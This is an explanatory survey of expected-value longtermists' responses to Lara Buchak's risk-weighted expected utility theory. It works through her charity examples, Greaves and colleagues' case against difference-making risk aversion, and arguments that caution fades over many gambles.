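# Expected-value longtermists' replies to Lara Buchak's risk-weighted approach

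## Buchak's rule for weighing risk and what it says about giving

Risk-weighted expected utility is a rule for choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton University, developed it as a rival to the standard rule, which ranks options by expected value, the average of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. (A ticket with a 1% chance of paying $500 has an expected value of $5.) Under Buchak's rule, a rational person may give the worse outcomes more weight than their probability. The rule matters for charitable giving, and especially for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in judging our options, or at least our largest philanthropic choices. The usual argument for longtermism relies on multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes, and its defenders have had to work out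 how much of that argument still holds if people may weigh risk as Buchak proposes.

### The expected-value case for longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, equate the value of an option with its expected value and measure value by total welfare. They estimate that 10^14 people are still to come if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Their main estimate, which allows for space settlement and conscious computers, is 10^24. Even on the smaller estimate, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Antimalarial bednets, their benchmark for doing good now, save about 0.025 lives per $100. Spending $100 on pandemic preparedness adds 200 million future lives in expectation on the main estimate, but only 0.02 on the smaller one, slightly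 fewer than the nets save. They think work on the dangers of advanced AI still does more good than the nets on the smaller estimate, though they concede that no hard quantitative evidence guides their figure for that work. So a good deal of the case rests on very large futures that may be quite unlikely, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the largest scenario one considers at all possible tends to account for most of the total.

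### Why depart from expected value?

Expected value depends on how good each outcome would be and how likely it is, but Buchak thinks a rational chooser has something further to decide. *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article taken largely from her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), compares two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. The standard theory correctly explains Alice's preference by the utility of money (how much she values it), which flattens out as she gets more. The theory has to explain Bob's preference in the same way, but that explanation is false for him.

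Picking utilities to fit a person's choices, as one could do for Bob, doesn't always work. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices for which it fails. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to $0, $1 million and $5 million gives both preferred options a higher expected utility than their alternatives.

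A common preference may still be mistaken. Buchak defends the rationality of this one with an account of what it is to take effective means to one's ends. Someone who knows how much she values each result, and how likely each act is to produce it, must still decide how much of a chance at something very good to give up to secure something moderately good. Expected utility theory requires everyone to decide this in the same way, but Buchak thinks rationality allows more than one. *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, by Ahmed, describes her position as the view that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference but not necessary. Her theory therefore permits a longtermist to go by expected value, and any claim that donors *ought* to be cautious needs a further argument.

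### The rule

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) explains the rule using the example of a trip to the beach. The trip has utility 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

We get the same number by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by its probability. The traveller is sure of at least 2, has a 0.8 chance of at least 1 more, and has a 0.4 chance of 3 more on top of that, so the total is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. Buchak keeps these steps but uses a risk function r to turn the probability of reaching each one into a new weight. With r(p) = p², the 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the 0.4 becomes 0.16, so the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

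In general, list the utilities of an option's outcomes from worst to best as u₁, u₂, … uₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The risk function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is convex, like p², the agent is risk-avoidant, and the less probable a gain is, the less it counts relative to its probability. In the extreme case, where r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, only the worst outcome counts. If r is strictly increasing, the rule respects stochastic dominance, meaning it ranks one option above another if the first is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some.

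The rule also accommodates Allais's choices. With r(p) = p² and getting nothing valued at zero, both choices follow from the rule whenever $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to the chooser as $1 million. Economists already had formulas of this form in the 1980s. Buchak adds a clean separation between how likely a person thinks an outcome is and how much weight she gives that likelihood, and a philosophical case for letting the weight vary.

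### Splitting a gift

Buchak first presented her work on charity as the Derek Parfit Memorial Lecture in Oxford in 2019. In this work, utility represents moral value, so a risk-avoidant donor dislikes variation in how good the world might turn out to be, regardless of how she feels about money.

Suppose a donor has $200 to divide as she likes between two charities, A and B. Each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on whether the charity's method works well, and a second $100 to the same charity does as much good as the first. Assume for now that the status quo is flat, meaning there is no uncertainty about how good the world will be if she gives nothing. If she maximizes expected value and thinks A is even slightly more likely to work well, she gives A all the money. If she thinks the two are equally likely to work well, she has no reason to prefer splitting the money or giving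 it all to one charity.

If each method has an even chance of working well, giving all $200 to A yields 2 or 4, which is worth 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 when r(p) = p². If the two charities succeed or fail independently, giving $100 to each yields 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which is worth 2.625. If exactly one of the two methods must work well, as might happen with research programmes built on rival accounts of what causes a disease, the split is worth 3 because it yields 3 for certain. Splitting gains nothing only if the charities always succeed or fail together. A risk-avoidant donor will even accept a slightly worse second charity in order to hedge.

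This reasoning depends on a flat status quo, and Buchak also considers what happens without one. Suppose a disease may be present, and that if it is, the world is 3 units worse and A's vitamins do more good. Giving to A then insures against the disease. With the same even odds and independence, the p² rule values giving $200 to A at 1.25 and the split at only 0.875. Other people's gifts can have a similar effect. If they already favour A over B by $200 or more, a risk-avoidant donor should give her whole $200 to B to hedge everyone's combined bet. Buchak also accepts Christian Tarsney's result that, if the status quo is spread widely enough, the gift with the higher expected value can stochastically dominate the split.

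What is left is a narrower case for splitting, though still wider than the one expected value allows. It applies most clearly to sums large enough to swamp the background risk, such as everybody's donations taken together. (It applies as well to donors who care about the difference their own money makes, since doing nothing makes no difference for certain.)

### Insurance, lottery tickets and sure things

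The part of the paper directly relevant to longtermism compares three kinds of programme. A *steady increase* programme raises the value of the status quo by a small fixed amount. Buchak's examples are charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, whose high probability of success she treats as certainty. *Existential insurance* lowers the small probability of something massively bad, as a campaign against nuclear weapons or for pandemic precautions might. An *existential lottery* ticket raises the small probability of something massively good, such as the colonisation of Mars.

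Buchak sets the bad outcome at −100, the neutral one at 0 and the good one at 100. She leaves the probabilities open, so this example uses 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 respectively. Insurance moves 0.01 of probability from the bad outcome to the neutral one, and the lottery ticket moves 0.01 from the neutral outcome to the good one. The steady programme raises the neutral outcome from 0 to about 1.11 without changing the other two. Each programme therefore adds 1 to expected utility, so an expected-value donor is indifferent between them.

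With r(p) = p², the status quo is worth −100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.05² × 100 = −9.5. Insurance raises the 0.95 to 0.96, which brings the total to −7.59. The lottery ticket raises the 0.05 to 0.06, which brings the total only to −9.39. The last column below repeats the sum for a risk-inclined donor, whose concave risk function gives extra weight to the better outcomes.

| Programme | Gain in expected utility | Gain with r(p) = p² | Gain with r(p) = √p |
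|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Steady increase | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Existential lottery | 1 | 0.11 | 2.13 |

The steady programme comes second in both risk columns, which Buchak calls surprising. A donor who is cautious about how the world turns out prefers insurance to the programme that is certain to help, because she wants her unit of good to land where things are worst. A donor who likes risk prefers the lottery ticket. The slope of the risk function explains this ranking. The value of insurance depends on the slope near probability 1, and the value of the lottery ticket depends on the slope near 0. The value of the steady programme depends on the average slope, which is never the highest of the three when the curve bends only one way.

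The result has two exceptions. Buchak notes in a footnote that a programme that adds exactly 1 in *every* state, including the catastrophic one, can beat insurance for someone extremely risk-avoidant, because insurance usually leaves some chance of the full catastrophe. With these numbers and a risk function of the form pᵏ, the exponent must exceed 102. The other exception is a risk function that bends both ways. Under r(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which is flat near 0 and near 1, the steady programme is worth 1.10, insurance 0.26 and the lottery ticket 0.31. Buchak's claim holds for the people she has in mind, who are either risk-avoidant throughout or risk-inclined throughout. The S-shaped attitude that she describes as common bends the opposite way from this function at small probabilities, which makes lottery tickets look better.

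### Ambiguity

On Buchak's account, the sure programme can be favoured by ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. For example, someone may have only a range of forecasts for how likely warm weather is. Buchak models ambiguity aversion with a rule called α-maximin, which computes an option's expected utility under each probability assignment the person takes seriously, then gives weight α to the highest result and 1 − α to the lowest. If the beach trip's expected utility ranges from 3.3 to 4.7 across the forecasts, a person with α = 0.25 values it at 3.65. A person is ambiguity-averse if their α is below 0.5.

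Nobody knows exactly how much a campaign against nuclear weapons lowers the chance of war. Suppose the existential programmes shift the probability of their target by somewhere between 0.005 and 0.015, rather than by exactly 0.01. A donor with α = 0.25 and no special attitude to risk then values each of them at 0.75 and the steady programme at 1. These values are the same whether the ambiguity concerns the worst outcomes or the best.

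Many people dislike both risk and ambiguity, but disliking risk favours insurance while disliking ambiguity counts against it. With r(p) = p² and α = 0.25, the insurance is worth 1.43, still more than the steady programme. If the range is widened to run from no effect to 0.02, the insurance's value drops to 0.96, slightly less than the steady programme's. So preferring malaria nets to pandemic precautions can be reasonable on Buchak's terms, but the preference would come from doubt about what the precautions achieve.

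Ambiguity aversion can also favour splitting a gift, provided the unknown probabilities constrain one another. If A's chance of working well is either 0.25 or 0.75, and B's is the other of those two values, then giving $100 to each has an expected utility of 3 either way, while giving $200 to A has an expected utility of 2.5 or 3.5, respectively.

### How far the comparison carries

All these rankings assume that the programmes have equal expected utility, which Buchak says is unrealistic. When their expected utilities differ, her results show only the direction in which each attitude shifts the comparison. The size of the shift depends on the risk function. With p², caution can at most double the expected gain from insurance, because the slope of p² is never more than 2, but there is no limit to how heavily it can discount lottery tickets. A slight increase in a one-in-a-million chance of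 something wonderful keeps only about two millionths of its expected value.

Buchak's examples also presuppose an aggregative theory of the good, one that adds up benefits and harms across people. The status quo already contains poverty, untreated illness and early death, so nuclear war is *massively* worse only if the number of people affected counts in roughly this way.

A related difficulty is whether work to prevent extinction is more like insurance or a lottery ticket. Buchak counts pandemic precautions as insurance because a catastrophe would be much worse than most of what might otherwise happen. But if a longtermist thinks most of the value of survival lies in a small chance of settling the galaxy, the work is closer to a lottery ticket. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% credence in humanity filling the Milky Way contributes 10^32 expected lives. The p² rule would weight that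 credence at one in a hundred million, cutting the contribution by a factor of ten thousand to 10^28, which is still far above their main estimate for the whole future.

### Whose giving, and whose attitude?

The conclusions so far take a donor's attitude to risk as given. Buchak leaves open which attitude a donor should bring to giving, and the prior question of whether giving is an individual or a collective enterprise. If each donor acts alone, her status quo includes everyone else's donations, and its uncertainty will usually be large relative to her own small gift. If donors give together, the status quo includes only what lies outside their collective giving, the sums are much larger, and the case for spreading them is stronger.

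On either view, the attitude could be that of the givers or of the people they are trying to help, or it could be an objective standard that applies whatever anyone feels. Buchak credits James Snowden with a complication in using the beneficiaries' attitudes. Different gifts help different people, so one must decide whether to combine across people first or across possible outcomes first. She thinks many of these options lead to caution about risk, ambiguity or both, since many people have those attitudes, and in earlier work she defended risk-avoidance as the required attitude in choices for others. But she also cites Michael Zhao's argument that the required attitude is neutrality.

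The 2023 paper does not choose among these answers. Buchak (2026) returned to the matter in a conference talk in July. She argued that taking a risk for another person is closely connected with distributing benefits and burdens among several people, and that a principle for such choices has to apply whether or not we know the person's attitude to risk.

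## Risk in the outcome and risk in one's own contribution

Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences…*, an early reply to Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, argues that risk aversion has no justification when a person's preferences are altruistic. He concludes that someone making a single gift should give all of it to one charity. He makes an exception for giving over time, where some short-term caution can be a reasonable way to keep a donor from losing the motivation to give. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, relies on the difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. He thinks we should maximize expected welfare when the welfare at stake is other people's.

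Buchak also thinks choices for others are special, but she concludes the opposite, that they call for caution. So the difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others doesn't settle how to treat risk unless someone shows which attitude to risk it supports.

### Two things to be cautious about

In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues object more narrowly to caution about how much good one does oneself. They leave room for caution about how the world turns out.

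The paper defines pure benevolence as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better. Wanting to make a difference isn't quite the same, because each person wants the difference to be their own. Suppose a child is drowning, there is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah would do the job better than Jacinta. If Jacinta jumps in first so that the rescue will be hers, she isn't acting out of benevolence. To set such cases aside, the paper measures the difference a person makes by how much better the world is if that person acts than if they do nothing.

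Even on this measure, there are odd results. Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe he will save 6 people and 14 will die, and if it is mild he will save 2 and 1 will die. If he always prefers to make the bigger difference, he must hope for the severe one. The authors don't rest much on this example, since Jon has no control over the landslide and his preference can't lead him to do anything bad. Their main argument concerns choices under uncertainty, where two kinds of risk aversion can come apart:

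- *Outcome risk aversion* is aversion to spread in how good the world as a whole turns out. Greaves and colleagues call it axiological risk aversion.
- *Difference-making risk aversion* is aversion to spread in how much good one's own action adds compared with doing nothing.

Two donors with $1,000 each show why the distinction matters. Mustafa is choosing between a charity that gives out malaria nets and one that treats children for worms. He thinks the nets are slightly better in expectation, but he gives each charity a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that he achieves nothing might fall to 25%. Evie accepts that preventing human extinction has the highest expected value, but she thinks the chance that her $1,000 will make the difference is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. Many people in Mustafa's position want to split the money, and many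 in Evie's want to fund health programmes instead. When asked why, they often say the alternative is too risky.

This explanation works for Evie only if the risk is in her own contribution. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, survival is worth 10^30 lives, and extinction is worth nothing. Her gift raises the chance of survival by 10^-24, which is worth a million lives in expectation. If she applies Buchak's rule, with r(p) = p², to how the world turns out, the gift is worth 1.6 million lives. If she applies it to the difference she makes, the gift is worth 10^-18 of a life, far less than malaria nets, which save about a quarter of a life for $1,000.

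If survival has less than an even chance, however, Evie's gift is worth less under p² than its expected value, though still vastly more than the nets. If survival might lead to a terrible future, outcome risk aversion could count in favour of extinction, as Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* Greaves and colleagues accept that outcome risk aversion can strengthen or weaken the case for reducing extinction risk. They cite *Risk aversion, ambiguity aversion and longtermism*, by Greaves, Mogensen and MacAskill, which was still an unpublished manuscript in 2022.

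Mustafa's case is less clear-cut, because Buchak's rule favours splitting when there is no uncertainty about the rest of the world. In the earlier example with two independent charities, splitting $200 was worth 0.125 units more than a single gift. But suppose the rest of the world could be at any of a hundred equally likely levels of goodness, spaced well apart and unrelated to how the charities perform. The advantage of splitting then falls to 0.00125 units, and a difference of even 0.1 per cent between the charities is enough to cancel it. Mustafa thinks one charity is better, so caution about the world gives him little reason to split a gift of $1,000.

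### Swap and sweeten

Greaves and colleagues next argue that difference-making risk aversion can lead a person to choose the plainly worse option. In their example, a fair coin toss determines how good the world will be, and x is a small positive number.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
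| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

A third option, C, would leave the world at 10 if the coin lands heads and 20 if it lands tails. C is A with heads and tails swapped, so a benevolent person should be indifferent between A and C. B is C with a little extra good added, so she should prefer B to A. B stochastically dominates A, because both are certain to reach at least 10 and have an even chance of reaching at least 20, but only B can reach 20 + x.

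A person who is averse to risk in the difference she makes may still choose A, which guarantees her a contribution of 10. If she applies Buchak's rule to her own contribution with r(p) = p², A is worth 10 and B is worth 5 + x/4, so she chooses A whenever x is below 20. The limit is the same if she maximizes expected utility and her utility is the square root of the difference she makes, since ½√(20 + x) equals √10 at x = 20. (The working paper gives 2.5 as the limit for square-root utility, which is too low.) At x = 19, she picks A even though it leaves the world at 15 on average and B would leave it at 24.5. The limit varies with the kind of risk aversion, but if her preferences are continuous, she always picks A for some small x.

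Buchak's rule gets this case right when it is applied to the state of the world. A is then worth 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 12.5, and B is worth 12.5 + x/4. A cautious person who considers the whole outcome no longer finds B risky, because B does its good when the coin lands tails, which is when the world would otherwise be at its worst.

The argument assumes that benevolence requires respecting stochastic dominance in how good the world is. Someone could deny that, but Buchak can't easily do so, since her own rule normally satisfies stochastic dominance.

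### Two donors who defeat each other

The second argument involves two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each fund a safe programme or a risky one. A safe programme saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, equivalent to losing x lives. A risky programme has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and the two risky programmes are linked so that exactly one will succeed.

The total is 4 − 2x if both men choose the safe programme and 4 for certain if both choose the risky one. But if each man applies r(p) = p² to his own contribution, he values the safe programme at 2 − x and the risky one at 1. He therefore picks the safe one whenever x is below 1, whatever the other does. At x = 0.9, they save the equivalent of 2.2 lives, when they could have saved 4 by both choosing the risky programme.

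Benevolent people can also end up with a worse result than necessary. They may be wrong about what the others will do, or disagree about the probabilities. They may also settle on a poor arrangement because each expects the others to. For example, two friends who would both rather eat curry may meet at the pizza place because each thinks the other will go there. The authors attribute these cases to faulty beliefs or poor communication, and want a definition that excludes them.

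A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody would prefer to switch, given what the others are doing. A group's preferences lead to *strong collective defeat of goodness* if there is some decision in which the members agree on the probabilities of the uncertain facts, but for every Nash equilibrium, some other combination of choices would be at least as good however those facts turn out, and better in at least one possible case. Rio and Renzo fit this definition because their only equilibrium is for both to choose the safe programme.

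People who maximize expected utility and share one utility function and one set of probabilities can never be in this position. If a combination of their choices has the highest expected utility, no member can do better by switching while the others play their part, because they all rank the combinations in the same way. That combination is therefore a Nash equilibrium. No other combination can be at least as good in every case and better in some, because it would then have a higher expected utility.

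This proof needs only a shared ranking of joint choices that never puts a certain improvement lower, and that need not be an expected-utility ranking. Agents who share a strictly increasing risk function, and apply Buchak's rule to total goodness, have such a ranking and so escape strong collective defeat too. They can still end up with the worse of two joint choices. If Rio and Renzo were both cautious about the total, with r(p) = p² and x = 0.5, each would want the safe programme if he expected the other to choose it (3 against 2.5), and the risky one if he expected the other to choose that (4 against 2.5). A phone call would be enough to solve this problem, as it would for the friends at the pizza place, but talking doesn't help when each cares only about the risk in his own contribution.

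Greaves and colleagues conclude that difference-making risk aversion isn't truly benevolent, though they admit that their argument isn't conclusive. Greaves explains one doubt about the argument in a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*. The result would be better if both agents acted differently, but neither can bring that about alone, so perhaps neither is failing in benevolence. She thinks the argument from stochastic dominance is harder to resist because it involves only one agent.

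### Donors with different degrees of caution

Another of the paper's examples is more awkward for Buchak. Hong is averse to risk in how the world turns out, and Liu is risk-neutral. Both care only about the total number of lives saved. A fair coin will be tossed. With particular numbers filled in, the lives saved are as follows, with heads first.

| | Liu does A | Liu does B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong does A | 50 or 150 | 10 or 210 |
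| Hong does B | 80 for certain | 40 or 140 |

Liu compares averages. If Hong does A, Liu gets 110 from B and 100 from A. If Hong does B, Liu gets 90 from B and 80 from A. So Liu does B. With r(p) = p², Hong also does better with B, by 80 to 75 if Liu does A and by 65 to 60 if Liu does B. They both do B, and whichever way the coin lands, ten fewer people are saved than if they had both done A.

This is strong collective defeat, and neither Hong nor Liu cares who makes the difference. Buchak's theory allows both their attitudes to risk. Greaves and colleagues suggest two ways to read the case. Perhaps at least one of the two isn't truly benevolent, because benevolence requires a particular degree of risk aversion, which might be none at all. Or perhaps the definition of defeat should exclude cases like this one, because Hong and Liu have failed to coordinate their attitudes to risk, much as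 people can fail to coordinate their probabilities.

The first reading, if right, counts against leaving altruists free to choose their own attitude to risk, but it doesn't show that they should be risk-neutral. Hong and Liu would also avoid the bad result if they were equally cautious. The risk-avoidance that Buchak has defended for choices on behalf of others could therefore solve the problem, provided it required the same degree of caution from everyone. If it only required everyone to be risk-avoidant to some degree, the same kind of conflict could still arise.

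### Unknown probabilities

Greaves and colleagues extend the argument to ambiguity aversion. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba and Rochana each pick an urn to bet on. Bussaba wins if the ball drawn from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball drawn from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5. If they both bet on the same urn, exactly one of them will win, so the total is certain to be 10.5 if they pick the unknown urn and 10 if they pick the known one.

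Suppose both women think the chance of black in the unknown urn is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Each expects to save between 4.2 and 6.3 lives by betting on that urn, compared with 5 on the known urn. Under the α-maximin rule with α = 0.25, which puts three quarters of the weight on the lowest estimate, the unknown urn is worth only 4.725 lives. Both therefore choose the known urn, so they defeat each other just as Rio and Renzo did.

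The argument from stochastic dominance doesn't apply to aversion to ambiguity in one's own contribution. An agent can have this aversion and still always choose the dominant option, at least where it dominates on every probability assignment she takes seriously. Greaves says in her talk that difference-making ambiguity aversion may therefore be easier to defend than difference-making risk aversion.

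People often cite ambiguity as a reason to prefer health programmes, which researchers can test in trials, to work on extinction. Greaves and colleagues reply that the danger of extinction is itself highly ambiguous, and that there is no particular reason to expect that trying to reduce it would make the world's prospects *more* ambiguous. This matters for Buchak's view that ambiguity aversion counts against existential insurance. For example, the chance of a catastrophe worth −100 might be 3% or 7%, with every other outcome at 0, and a campaign might cut it by 0.6 of a percentage point in one case and 1.4 in the other. A donor with α = 0.25 values the campaign at 1.2 if the larger cut comes where the danger is greater, but at only 0.8 if it comes where the danger is smaller, so she prefers it to a programme that adds 1 for certain only in the first case. Whether ambiguity aversion counts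 against the campaign therefore depends on how its effect varies with the size of the danger.

### Defending a concern with one's own contribution

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people are attached to making a difference because they want their lives to mean something. A donor whose bed nets save hundreds of children has done something significant with her life. If she funds work on extinction that turns out to change nothing, she may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues don't assume that benevolence is the whole of morality, so they can't dismiss this motive just because it isn't purely benevolent. They reply that most of these donors set out to find meaning *by being benevolent*. Once these donors see that their preferences work against benevolence, they can't easily maintain that acting on those preferences makes their lives more meaningful.

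This answer applies only to donors who started with that aim. It also doesn't explain why people sometimes object when somebody else spends a fortune on a long shot, since the objectors' own lives are no less meaningful if it fails. These objectors might care about the difference a whole community makes. Greaves and colleagues note that Rio and Renzo would avoid defeat if they were averse to risk in what they achieve together. But Greaves and colleagues see no obvious reason to limit the group to those two rather than include everyone, and widening it seems to lead back to ordinary benevolence.

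Another approach is to change how one measures the difference one makes. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, has some sympathy for the view but thinks the standard version favours doing nothing too strongly. Suppose two cases are equally likely, and a tornado will occur only in the first if someone does nothing and only in the second if she acts. The two options are equally good, but if she is averse to risk in her own contribution, she will do nothing, because acting might make things worse. Since almost any action has remote side effects of this kind, she may rarely act.

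St Jules considers several repairs, including these:

- **Discount large gains and large losses alike.** This removes the bias against acting in the tornado case. It doesn't help with swap and sweeten, though, where no option does any harm and the agent still discounts the larger gain.
- **Line up the outcomes before comparing them.** The agent compares the worst outcome of acting with the worst outcome of doing nothing, then the next worst with the next worst, and so on. In swap and sweeten, A then adds 10 and 10 while B adds 10 and 10 + x, so she correctly picks B. But these are no longer the differences she would actually make in each case, which were what the view was supposed to be about.
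- **Compare every option with every other.** Doing nothing then has no special status, but the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. It can also favour long shots. Compared with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives, saving one life for certain has a tiny chance of falling short by almost a million, and a risk-averse agent may give that shortfall great weight.

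The repair that deals with stochastic dominance does so by giving up the agent's interest in the difference she herself makes in each case. This supports Greaves and colleagues' view that this interest is the source of the trouble.

### Which results the objection reaches

The choice between the two kinds of risk aversion can reverse a ranking of charities. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy applies Buchak's rule both to the state of the world and to the difference a donation makes. The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of good and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000. The units can differ between columns, so it is best to compare scores within each column.

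| Project | Expected value | Buchak's rule, state of the world | The same with high ambiguity aversion | Buchak's rule, difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, long-lasting effect, risky | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Extinction risk, long-lasting effect, conservative | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Extinction risk, shorter effect, risky | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Extinction risk, shorter effect, conservative | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
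| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky projects have a higher expected value than the conservative ones, but they are also less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. In the last column, a project gets credit only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and the chance that it does harm gets extra weight. The donor in that column needs a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people before she will give up saving 10 for certain, while an expected-value donor needs only 1%. Duffy finds that even a donor who needs 3% would reject all the extinction projects. Many of Duffy's inputs are guesses, so the changes of sign are more informative than the exact scores. The fourth column shows that a donor who applies Buchak's rule to the state of the world may still reject the risky projects if she is sufficiently averse to uncertainty about how they affect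 the chance of catastrophe.

Buchak's main results, including her ranking of existential insurance above a steady programme for risk-avoidant donors, concern risk in how the world turns out. Greaves and colleagues don't dispute caution about outcomes, and they say that stochastic dominance is compatible with risk aversion in general. They object only to her remark that the case for splitting donations also holds for donors who care about the difference their own money makes. If they are right, a small donor who splits her money for that reason isn't being purely benevolent.

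## Whether caution fades when many gambles are taken together

Greaves and colleagues allow caution about how the world turns out, but other philosophers argue that such caution makes little practical difference. They reason that each of us makes many risky choices and luck tends to even out over a long series, so someone who considers the whole series together should choose much as an expected-value maximizer would. Most of these philosophers aren't defending longtermism, but longtermists can use their arguments against anyone who rejects a long shot out of caution.

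In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series must also refuse the series. Buchak's rule permits refusing one bet and taking the hundred, which looks like a point in its favour, but *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) turns this into an objection. Most of us already face something like the hundred bets over a lifetime, as we choose investments, trains and lunches. If we plan ahead and use Buchak's rule, we will take each small bet just as an expected-utility maximizer would, and the rule will no longer justify the everyday caution that made it attractive.

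### Why three gambles can be better than one

Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, applies this reasoning to a planner who takes risks with other people's wellbeing. (Stefánsson uses "longtermism" only for the view that planners should take a long perspective, which is much weaker than Greaves and MacAskill's thesis.) Each gamble has an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2, so its expected value is 0.5. With r(p) = p², one gamble is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, and the planner refuses it. Two independent gambles are worth −2 + (0.75² + 0.25²) × 3 = −0.125, so she refuses them too. Three are worth −3 + (0.875² + 0.5² + 0.125²) × 3, or about 0.09, and she accepts. If a doctor can offer the gamble to 100 patients, the expected gain is 50, the chance of a net loss is about 0.0004, and the bundle is worth about 41.5 with the same r.

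The rule becomes more favourable because independent risks partly cancel. Under p², an option is worth the average result of the worse of two independent tries, because if one try has probability p of reaching a given level, both have probability p² of reaching it. With a hundred gambles, the expected gain is a hundred times as large as with one, but the worse try's average shortfall from that expected gain is only about eleven times as large. If the gambles all succeed or fail together, their risks don't cancel, so three of them amount to one gamble with triple the stakes, worth −0.75.

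Stefánsson also makes an informal argument about policies that a government can stop if they fail. Suppose legalizing a drug has an even chance of harming each generation by 100 units or benefiting each by 200. The gambles aren't independent, because the policy succeeds or fails for every generation alike. But if the government would end a failed policy after one generation and keep a successful one for two, the experiment's value under the p² rule is −100 + 0.25 × 500 = 25, compared with −25 when only one generation counts. If nobody can stop the policy, each generation counted lowers its value by 25. As a warning, Stefánsson cites Sweden's opening of state-funded schooling to private companies in the 1990s, which created a wealthy lobby for keeping the system after most experts had come to think it harmful.

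As Thoma reports, Buchak had already proved in *Risk and Rationality* that a gamble's average value per repetition approaches its expected utility as the number of repetitions grows without limit. She also observed, in a passage that Wilkinson quotes in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, that more cautious people need more repetitions.

A cautious donor may have to face a choice very many times before she prefers to gamble. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. The long shot is better in expectation by only a hundredth of a cure, and under p² the donor must face the choice about 320,000 times before taking the long shot every time is the better option. (Eleven long shots, the number Wilkinson gives, are worth only about 1.1 cures under this rule, against 11 for certain.) If two options have exactly the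 same expected value, no number of repetitions will make a cautious donor indifferent. For example, she will still prefer 100 certain cures to 100 even chances of two cures or none.

### From a policy to a single choice

Nobody in this debate disputes that caution fades over a long enough series of independent gambles if one policy has the higher expected value each time. The dispute is over what this implies for someone facing just one such gamble. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that she should nearly always choose by expected value. The argument covers moral choices in general and doesn't depend on longtermism.

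Zhao's main example is an official responding to a disease that has infected 1,000 people. One response has an even chance of saving everybody or nobody, and the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the 400, and so would someone using the p² rule, which values the risky response at 250. But suppose a hundred officials face this choice and their results are independent. If they all take the risk, there is only about a 1.8% chance that they save fewer people than if they all choose the certain 400. (Zhao gives 2.8%, which seems to include ties.) Under p², taking the risk is already the better policy for a group of eight officials.

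Zhao recognizes that this small probability won't persuade a cautious person by itself, since being cautious means giving bad results extra weight. The argument relies instead on a principle Zhao calls *long-run preference*. It compares two series of choices in which each option in the first has a higher expected value than its counterpart in the second. A rational agent will prefer the first series, unless she is extraordinarily risk-averse, on three conditions:

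- The series are long enough.
- The results of the options are all independent.
- The series are "well-behaved". Among other things, no single decision has stakes that swamp the rest.

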